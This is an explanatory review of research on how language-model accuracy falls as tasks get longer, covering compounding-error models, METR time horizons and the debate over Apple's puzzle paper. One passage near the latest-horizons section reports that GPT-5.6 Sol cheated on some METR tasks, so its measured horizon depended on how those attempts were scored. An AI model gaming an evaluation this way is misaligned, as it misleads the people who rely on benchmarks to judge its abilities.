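Long outputs scored higher than short ones on both the easy and the hard items, but 27 points lower overall because most long outputs were attempts at hard items.

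Output length doesn't always rise with difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues found that models generated more reasoning tokens as puzzles grew, but then fewer as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed.

Comparing several attempts at the same item removes the differences between items, but it doesn't show whether writing more causes errors. A model that makes a mistake early on may write more to correct it, in which case the error caused the length. To test whether length causes errors, researchers have to change the amount of reasoning themselves and keep the items the same. The multiplication tests of GPT-5 with minimal and maximal reasoning did this, and GPT-5 made far fewer errors with more reasoning.

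## How the error rate grows with the number of steps

A model that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still fail most long problems, because each step is another chance to go wrong. How fast its success rate falls as problems get longer depends on whether it can correct its mistakes and whether problems of the same length are equally hard.

### The simplest model

Suppose a solution needs $n$ steps and a model gets each one right with the same probability $p$, the step accuracy. Suppose also that an error at one step doesn't affect the others, and that the model never corrects a mistake. The chance of a flawless solution is then $p$ multiplied by itself $n$ times, or $p^n$. To find the horizon length at a success level $s$, we set $p^n = s$ and take logarithms of both sides:

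$$n \ln p = \ln s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Step accuracy | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.003% | 0% | 6.6 steps | 2.1 steps |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

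When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that progress can therefore look slow on short tests while the horizon grows quickly. For the 50% horizon to grow from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 70.7%, 84.1%, 91.7%, 95.8%, 97.9% and 98.9%. The last doubling takes a gain of only about one percentage point.

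### Does compounding doom long answers?

In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same arithmetic to reach a pessimistic conclusion. One of the slides in LeCun's talk had the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". ("Autoregressive" refers to writing one token at a time.) The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each new token has some chance $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers.
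2. This chance is the same for every token, whatever came before.
3. Once the answer has left that set, the model can't bring it back.
4. So an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which falls exponentially as the answer gets longer.
5. So these models can't be relied on for long answers.

The algebra is correct, but the premises are doubtful. Even if GPT-5 used only 5,000 tokens for each long multiplication, its 97.8% success rate implies at most one fatal error in about 225,000 tokens. It also did far worse when it wrote less, though it should have done better if every extra token only added risk.

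Steps are not all equally likely to go wrong, because most tokens are easy to get right. If only one in 50 tokens of a 10,000-token answer could be wrong, and the model gets each of those 200 right 99% of the time, the answer has a 13% chance of being correct. If all 10,000 tokens were equally risky, the chance would be practically zero. The chance of success still falls exponentially when steps differ in difficulty. A solution with 50 steps at 100% accuracy and 50 at 98% succeeds 36% of the time, almost exactly as often as one with 100 steps at 99%.

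Differences between items matter much more. Suppose a model has 100% step accuracy on half the items and 98% on the other half. Its average step accuracy is still 99%, but its success rate at 100 steps is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.00)^{100} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.98)^{100} = 0.50 + 0.07 = 57\%$$

rather than 37%. At 1,000 steps it still solves half the items, and its success rate never falls below 50%. Errors also seem to become rarer as the solutions go on. The chance of a mistake is 1% at the first step but only 0.23% at step 101 among the solutions that are still flawless, because most of those belong to the easy half. The model hasn't become any more careful.

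Errors that cluster in a few attempts have a similar effect. If all of a model's mistakes fall in 5% of its attempts, the other 95% contain no mistakes, however long they are.

Correcting errors also raises the 50% horizon. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps but finds and fixes nine out of ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the horizon rises from 69 steps to 693, assuming that checking introduces no new errors. An uncorrected error also doesn't always make the final answer wrong. Fine-tuned GPT-3 reached some correct products through faulty working.

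Part of LeCun's argument still holds. If uncorrected fatal errors occur at a fixed rate on every item, a long enough answer will almost certainly fail. The same is true of a person doing sums on paper. Nothing in the argument implies that developers can't keep lowering the rate.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no outside knowledge or planning. The prompt gives 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At each turn the researchers name one or more words, and the model looks up their values and adds them to a running total. In one example, the first words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), so the total is 57. The next are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), which bring the total to −39.

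The researchers first tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, giving them one word per turn and requiring them to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models went more turns without a mistake, although the small ones already had the knowledge the task requires.

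The models were almost perfect at individual operations, when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. They got slowly worse when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and worse still when they also had to look the numbers up.

Accuracy on single turns also fell as the conversation went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if its total followed from the model's previous total, even if that one was wrong. They considered two possible causes of the decline, the growing length of the text and the model's own mistakes in it. To separate them, they rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

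Both explanations were partly right. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, but the drop was smaller in larger models. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a clean history. Planted errors lowered accuracy further, in large models as well as small ones. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it comes from training models to continue text plausibly, since another wrong answer is a plausible continuation of a series of wrong answers.

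Self-conditioning makes recovery from mistakes harder, so in long tasks where some mistakes are tolerable, one error could lead to many. It can't shorten the horizon as defined here, because a model's first mistake already ends its flawless run.

When the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, earlier errors no longer made later ones more likely, and accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that training on whether the final result is correct makes a model less likely to continue a pattern of errors. Another is that the software deleted the earlier reasoning from the conversation, so the model worked on each turn afresh. Prompting Gemma3 models to think step by step did not have the same benefit. Telling models to recheck their totals did not reliably help either. The Gemma3 models improved at first but soon ran out of space,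 and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

The researchers then put all the words in a single turn and searched for the largest number that a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not manage more than six. With it, the leading models of 2025 did far better. The last column below uses the formula to work out what constant step accuracy would give each result:

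| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 completed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their implied step accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, so a short test would hardly distinguish them. The step counts are rough because the researchers used only 20 to 50 attempts for the expensive models. With 20 attempts, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of nearly 18 points.

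Adding a list of numbers is also easier than solving most long problems, because a model can add parts of the list in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrix multiplications. The results were similar. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but could handle many more with it.

### The same steps in a longer problem

The $p^n$ model assumes that a step is equally hard in a short problem and a long one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this with chains of small calculations. The language model was given a starting digit and two lists of numbers. It multiplied the digit by the first number in one list and added the first number in the other, then did the same to the result with the next pair. If the starting digit is 2 and the first pair is 3 and 1, the first result is 7. Each 24-step problem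 was the first half of a 48-step problem.

Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, attempted 100 such problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts (87%) when the problem ended there, but in only 573 (72%) when the problem continued to step 48. If accuracy per step were constant, the 87% on the short problems would imply a 76% chance of getting all 48 steps right, but on the longer problems the model was already below 76% at step 24.

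The effect appeared in three more experiments with new problems. In one, a different model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 31.5 points lower on the first 48 steps when the problem had 96 steps. To find the cause, Zhao gave the models the longer lists but asked only for the first half of the results. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists accounted for most of the drop, and asking for more results added little. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop.

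So predictions based on step accuracy from short problems can be too optimistic for long ones. These are fairly small open models, and the size of the effect may differ in the strongest current models.

### Chains of equalities

In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of equalities between variables, such as $a_1 = a_2$ and $a_2 = a_3$, and asked whether two of the variables were equal. The depth of a question is the number of equalities in the shortest chain connecting the two variables. The lists were random and had up to 144 variables in the main tests.

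With 144 variables, DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking made errors on about 4.4% of questions at depth 1, 58% at depth 2 and 85% at depth 3. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would give an error rate of 50%, so the last figure is much worse than chance, although Zheng and colleagues call it near-random. The right answer is always yes when a chain connects two variables, so the model must have answered no to most questions about variables that weren't directly linked.

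The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did much better, with an error rate of about 0.04% at depth 3 and 0.78% at depth 7. A constant step accuracy can't explain this rise, although the researchers attribute it to errors multiplying along the chain. When errors are this rare, the error rate under $p^n$ grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, so it would be about 0.09% at depth 7, less than an eighth of the measured rate.

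The extra errors may come from searching, though this is only a guess. The prompt doesn't identify which equalities form the chain, so the model has to follow others that don't lead to the answer. If the number of variables to check doubled with each extra link, four more links would multiply it by 16. If the error rate grew in proportion, it would rise from 0.04% to 0.64%, fairly close to the measured 0.78%.

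Thinking again greatly reduced the error rate. On the hardest lists with 144 variables, DeepSeek-V3.2's error rate was about 90% without thinking and 1% with it. GPT-5-mini's highest error rate was also about 1%, while DeepSeek-R1's was 3.4%.

### A proposed law of accuracy

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, propose that an ideal reasoning model's accuracy $A$ on an item $x$ should follow

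$$A(x) = e^{-\lambda \kappa(x)}$$

where $\kappa(x)$ is the number of elementary steps in the shortest correct solution and $\lambda$ is a constant for each model. The logarithm of accuracy then falls in proportion to complexity. This is the $p^n$ model in another notation, with $\lambda = -\ln p$.

Nobody can compute the shortest solution in general, so the researchers tested two consequences of the law. One is that accuracy should fall as problems need more steps. They wrote 40 questions that each repeat an operation, with versions requiring 1 to 30 repetitions, and gave them to 11 models. Every model's accuracy tended to fall as repetitions increased, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.98. But a rank correlation only measures how consistently accuracy falls, so a linear decline and a sudden collapse could produce the same values.

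The law also predicts that a model's accuracy on two unrelated questions combined is the product of its accuracies on each, which is a better test of the law's shape. If a model solves one question 80% of the time and the other 70% of the time, it should solve both 56% of the time. The researchers combined 250 pairs of questions from different areas of mathematics, and the logarithms of the accuracies did not add up as the law predicts. On average, the deviation was about half the predicted value for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and more than twice the predicted value for the worst.

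Some of that deviation must be noise, because the researchers sampled only eight answers per question. Still, the experiment does not support multiplying accuracies, and the law remains a hypothesis about ideal models.

### When gradual gains look like jumps

Many benchmarks give no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose six successive versions of a model must produce a ten-digit number, and each version gets one more digit right on average than the last. If errors in the digits are independent, the scores are:

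| Average digits right | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 100% |

From the bottom row alone, it might look as if the first three versions couldn't do the task at all and the last two suddenly learned it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that this explains many reports of abilities appearing abruptly as models grow. When they rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by how many tokens of each answer were wrong, the apparent jumps became gradual improvements.

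Partial credit is more useful for forecasting because it shows progress before a model gets any complete answers right. But for someone who needs the exact number, the jump in fully correct answers is a real improvement, because a product with one wrong digit is useless. If a model did suddenly learn a method, such as carrying, its score could jump with or without partial credit.

The choice of scale can create a sudden drop in the same way, as in the Tower of Hanoi. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* applies the compounding formula to that puzzle and to Checkers Jumping, where swapping two rows of counters takes only $(N+1)^2 - 1$ moves at size $N$. With a step accuracy of 99.9%, going from size 10 to size 13 lowers the success rate from 89% to 82% in Checkers Jumping and from 36% to 0.03% in the Tower of Hanoi.

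### Time horizons and half-lives

Most practical tasks don't have a defined number of steps, so METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their length by how long they take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first do most of the tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI agent (a model with tools that can take many actions in a row) then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the time people needed, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need, and agents are usually several times faster.

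Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a very simple rule could explain the results. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, uses the term *hazard rate* for the chance of failing in the next moment after surviving until then. If an agent's hazard rate is constant for each minute of human work, its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

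$$S(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is its 50% time horizon. This is the $p^n$ model with minutes in place of steps, and the horizon acts like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord suggested that tasks might consist of many subtasks, any of which can end the attempt, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

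The rule predicts that the 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. We can compare this with METR's estimates for two models. The GPT-5 figures are those that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes from METR:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, measured | 80% horizon, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |

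Ord considered the difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be within the margin of error, but the prediction for GPT-5 is much further off. People didn't fit the rule either. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

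$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale, and $k$ describes how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, falls if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Every model had a $k$ significantly below 1, usually around 0.6, and for people it was about 0.37. With $k = 0.6$, the predicted 80% horizon for GPT-5 is about 21 minutes, much closer to the measured 25.

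The choice of curve matters most when users need very high reliability. When extrapolated from GPT-5's 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about two minutes with a constant hazard and about seven seconds with the $k = 0.6$ curve. The type of curve METR uses gives a third estimate and fits the data slightly better. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain. METR does not report them because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

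### Does an agent's risk of failure really fall during a task?

The mixture of easy and hard items described earlier produces a curve with $k$ below 1 even when the hazard of each item stays constant, because the long tasks that agents complete are more likely to be the easy ones. The curve therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

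In METR's data, tasks that take people about the same time often differ in difficulty for a model. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If these tasks were equally hard for GPT-5, it would have had mixed results on most of them.

Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao made it precise. If the 80% horizon on METR's type of curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve could have come from tasks whose hazards are constant but differ between tasks, or from tasks whose hazards rise. GPT-5's 80% horizon is 18% of its 50% horizon, so its curve is consistent with both. Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard and got a fitted $k$ of 0.53, even lower than the values for real models.

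Repeated attempts at the same tasks help separate the two explanations because they show how much the tasks differ. An anonymous analysis that Zhao discusses used repeated attempts to correct for these differences and found values of $k$ above 1, meaning that the risk rises during a task. But the correction required assuming that tasks of different lengths are equally hard per minute of work, apart from random variation. The arithmetic experiments give reason to doubt this, since the same steps were harder in longer problems.

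The constant hazard could therefore still be roughly right within individual tasks, even though it gives wrong forecasts across a varied set of tasks.

### The latest horizons

Time horizons have grown quickly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that GPT-4's was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was more than two hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

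The 80% horizons are much shorter than the 50% horizons. If the ratio between the two were the same for Opus 4.6 as for GPT-5, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would be about 2.2 hours, whereas a constant hazard rate would give 3.9 hours. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the ratio varies between models. Opus 4.5 had an exceptionally long 50% horizon for its time but, as Ord notes, only an average 80% horizon.

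METR is also running out of tasks that are long enough. It warned in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

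Uncertainty about how long tasks take people also affects the estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

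GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon depended mainly on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Metavert gives it as about 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures, 71 hours if METR leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

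## Whether failure on large puzzles shows a limit of reasoning

A model whose success rate falls as problems grow may be making occasional slips, or it may lack a method that works at every size. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from a team at Apple, argued that reasoning models lack such a method. The paper drew replies within days, and one of the best-known contained errors of its own.

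### Four puzzles at growing sizes

Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles because they doubted that contest mathematics could show how difficulty affects a model. The models they tested did worse on the 2025 AIME problems than on the 2024 ones, although human contestants did better on the 2025 problems, so the 2024 problems may have been in the training data. Researchers can make a puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi larger one disk at a time without changing its rules, and a program can check every move.

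Besides the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, the team used Checkers Jumping and Blocks World. In Checkers Jumping, equal numbers of red and blue checkers face each other across one empty cell and have to swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the empty cell or jump over one checker of the other colour to reach it, but it can't move backward. In Blocks World, the solver has to merge two stacks of blocks into one in a given order, with a third space to work in.

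The team mainly compared models that reason at length with closely related models that don't: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and with thinking off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, without tools and with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The model had to list every move in a fixed format, and the team filtered out attempts that ignored it. An attempt failed if it included a single illegal move, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest.

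On the smallest puzzles, models without thinking did as well as or better than models with thinking, and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a size that varied by puzzle, accuracy fell to zero with or without thinking. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and in River Crossing, most failed at three pairs.

Claude's chains of thought also changed as the puzzles grew. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then tried wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and found the correct one late. With eight or more disks, its chains of thought contained almost no correct solutions. Near the point of failure, Claude began using fewer reasoning tokens, even though it was well below the token limit.

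The team then added a procedure for the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt. The procedure moves $n$ disks by moving the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, moving the largest disk, and putting the $n-1$ back on top, with the same steps used for each smaller stack. The models still failed at about the same number of disks.

### From the results to the conclusion

Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

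1. For each puzzle, one general method works at every size, and the prompt contains all the rules.
2. Above a certain size, the models failed completely.
3. They had enough room to write out the solution, and they failed even when the prompt contained the method.
4. A system that could reason in general would go on succeeding, because a larger puzzle only needs more steps of the same kind.
5. So the models can't reason in general.

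### Puzzles without a solution

No method solves River Crossing at every size. The first version of the paper used a three-person boat for all the larger puzzles, and Lawsen pointed out that such a boat can't take six or more pairs across. The models still received zero for failing to solve those puzzles.

Lawsen's further claim, that the models got these zeros for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, is too generous to the models. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave River Crossing to OpenAI's o4-mini without tools, and it sometimes declared solvable versions "logically impossible" too. If a model also says this about solvable puzzles, a correct answer about six pairs is weak evidence that it worked anything out.

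Shojaee and colleagues removed every River Crossing puzzle with six or more pairs from the current version of their paper. They reply that this changes little, because most models already failed with three pairs. With three pairs, Claude typically broke a rule by about the fourth of the 11 crossings.

Lawsen also objects to the Blocks World prompt, which required the fewest possible moves even though the checking program accepted any valid solution. A model that followed the prompt was therefore working on a harder problem than the one the team graded. This could matter a lot for large stacks, but the models had trouble with small ones too. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in only 44% of its attempts with four blocks, where the shortest solution takes seven moves.

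### Room to write the moves

At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks about 82,000, so no model could have solved 13 disks within 64,000 tokens. Khan and colleagues estimate eight tokens per move and arrive at the same limit of 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

However, the models failed long before they reached that limit. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, makes this point in Apple's defence.

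Lawsen's first draft seemed to explain even the early failures. Lawsen assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves so far after each move, which would use up 64,000 tokens at about seven disks, almost exactly where the models began to fail. But readers pointed out that the models don't do this, and Lawsen withdrew the calculation and corrected a mistake in the number of tokens per move. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, and Marcus reports in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that the comment began as a joke.

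The revised comment argues instead that the models choose to stop early. In someone else's rerun of the Tower of Hanoi, a model wrote that the pattern continues and "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This would help explain why the chains of thought became shorter near the point of failure, but it doesn't fit the errors very well. Stopping early would leave the list of moves incomplete, but it wouldn't explain why, with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50.

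A model that has stopped working through the moves might still write a list to satisfy the format, and that list would contain early errors. Apple's data can't rule this out. To test it, researchers would have to make the model keep reasoning on the larger puzzles and see whether the errors disappeared.

The format filter makes the results harder to interpret. If it removed attempts in which a model declined to list the moves, the reported accuracy covers only attempts in which the model listed them, even carelessly.

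### Whether small errors add up to a collapse

Khan and colleagues argue that Apple should have compared its results with what compounding errors would produce. A model that gets 99.99% of moves right has only a 44% chance of solving a 13-disk puzzle, which takes 8,191 moves. They also object that the paper reports averages without confidence intervals. This omission matters most for medium-sized puzzles, where 25 attempts leave a wide margin of error. But even 25 failures in 25 attempts are compatible with a success probability of up to about 11%.

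Errors compounding at a constant rate per move don't explain the fall in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi, though. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, an essay Marcus wrote just after the paper appeared, puts Claude's accuracy below 80% with seven disks and close to zero with eight. If it was 75% with seven, a constant accuracy per move would give about 56% with eight, since eight disks take about twice as many moves.

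A related objection is that the models failed because of unlucky random draws. Shojaee and colleagues responded by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0, which should have removed the errors if the right move were always the most likely one. R1 still failed at eight disks, where it had succeeded in 18% of attempts with ordinary sampling, so unlucky draws can't be the only cause.

They also conclude that sampling "helps delay collapse", but the evidence for this is weak. There is only one eight-disk puzzle, and a model gives nearly the same response every time at temperature 0, so the temperature 0 result amounts to little more than one attempt. A model with an 18% chance of success would fail a single attempt 82% of the time.

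The position of the first error is more informative. The method is recursive, so the shortest solution for eight disks is also the first 255 moves of the shortest solution for ten, which is in turn the first 1,023 moves of the one for twelve. A solver that follows the method should therefore find the first 255 moves equally easy in all three puzzles. In Apple's tests, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten. With twelve disks, models sometimes failed before move 50.

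These figures are rough, and attempts vary, but they suggest the models weren't following one procedure in the same way at every puzzle size. This supports Apple's view better than the fall to zero does, because almost any fallible solver would fall to zero on a large enough puzzle.

### Following a method from the prompt

Critics also argued that including the procedure in the prompt didn't help because it gave the models no new information. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so in their view the models could already produce the procedure.

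Shojaee and colleagues replied with a new experiment on Checkers Jumping, a less familiar puzzle with shorter solutions. Supplying a procedure again made no real difference. But this procedure searches for a solution by trying each possible move in turn and backtracking when it gets stuck, so a model that follows it still has to write out the whole search. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can carry out a known sequence of steps.

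Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, describe three patterns of checkers that make the puzzle unsolvable. A much better method is to make any legal move that avoids creating one of these patterns. Every such move is safe, so the solver never has to backtrack.

The Tower of Hanoi experiment is a fairer test because its procedure leads directly to the solution. But the procedure is recursive, so a model has to keep track of smaller stacks nested inside larger ones, up to eight levels deep. The rule of moving the smallest disk on every other turn requires much less tracking, and a model might follow it for longer.

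### Asking for a program

Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. That solution has 32,767 moves, far too many to write out within Apple's token limit. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy", with responses under 5,000 tokens, but gives no figures and says the budget was too small to run enough trials for a reliable estimate.

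Success here suggests that the models know a correct method, but it doesn't show that they worked it out, because the program is in many textbooks and tutorials. Marcus compares the objection to a student's complaint about having to integrate by hand in an exam when software could do it. The teacher already has the answer and wants to know whether the student understands the method. Shojaee and colleagues use the same comparison in their reply.

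Khan and colleagues tested a less familiar case, giving o4-mini and GPT-4o a Python interpreter and asking them to take 20 pairs across the river in a boat for four. GPT-4o correctly rejected an exhaustive search as too slow, but then ran a faulty plan and presented an invalid solution. The first plan from o4-mini was also faulty, but the model simulated it, found the fault and switched to a plan that moves people in pairs, which worked.

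This is better evidence of problem-solving than a textbook program, though it comes from a few logged conversations. The puzzle is also easier than it sounds. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back until everyone is across. Every crossing is safe because nobody is separated from their own agent. Moving 20 pairs this way takes 37 crossings and no searching. Moving three pairs in a boat for two takes only 11 crossings but requires a move that seems to undo progress.

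Both models also used Python to solve smaller versions, including one with five pairs and a boat that holds three. They usually wrote a program to search through the possible arrangements. Khan and colleagues conclude that Apple measured the handicap of working without tools, not a limit of machine reasoning. Their results show that a model with tools can solve these puzzles, but they can't show that the model could have done the search itself, which is what Apple was testing.

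### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length, without tools. They made a separate request for every move. Each request contained a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the new position.

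Ordinary software passed the position from one request to the next. For each move, it requested answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the team had found that such responses were more likely to be wrong.

If a single response is right with probability $p$, and the responses are independent, the right answer reaches a lead of $k$ votes over one wrong alternative with probability

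$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

To solve the whole puzzle, the right answer has to win all 1,048,575 votes. The formula gives these chances:

| Lead needed | 1% of responses wrong | 0.1% of responses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a small increase in the lead is enough for a puzzle with many more moves.

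The calculation depends on the errors being independent. If the model kept making the same mistake at the same position, the votes would agree on a wrong answer. In a trial that ran the model twice on 10,000 random positions, it didn't get any position wrong both times. In the full puzzle, most moves needed only the first three votes, but one took 18 rounds. The first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, particularly when the team kept long or badly formatted responses.

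When a small model saw one position at a time, its error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the team added disks. This rules out one explanation of Apple's findings, that the individual moves of a large tower are too hard for a language model. The failures seem to come from having to produce hundreds of moves in one response.

Meyerson and colleagues split the task into moves, supplied the strategy, and used software for memory and checking, so their result doesn't show that a model can solve a large tower unaided. But the strategy was hardly beyond the models, since the researchers say they used the one that language models most often suggest when asked to solve the puzzle.

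### Where splitting the task fails

Pushkin and Abbé tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping and found that it can fail completely. They tested several models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort. The models had no tools, but the prompt included the rule for finding safe moves. Asking for one move at a time usually worked better than asking for the whole solution, as it did with the Tower of Hanoi.

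But the errors were distributed very differently. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every move. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors at most positions but was wrong more than half the time at a few. GPT-5.2 also had such high-error positions, but they were mostly different from o4-mini's.

Voting lowers accuracy at these positions. If a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, sampling until one answer leads by three votes selects the right answer only 23% of the time. With a required lead of ten, this drops below 2%.

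Pushkin and Abbé's own method, LEAD, first asks for the next move several times. If the answers disagree, it asks the model to predict eight moves ahead, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and takes a vote on what these predictions say about the move in question. A model that gets a position wrong when it starts there may get it right when it arrives from an earlier one. The results for GPT-5.2, based on 50 runs at each size:

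| Checkers per side | Moves | One move at a time | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 always solved the puzzle with 14 checkers a side, never with 15, and almost always with 16. Someone who tested only 14 and 15 would have reported a collapse. One or two hard positions that occur only at some sizes can explain this pattern, but the number of moves can't.

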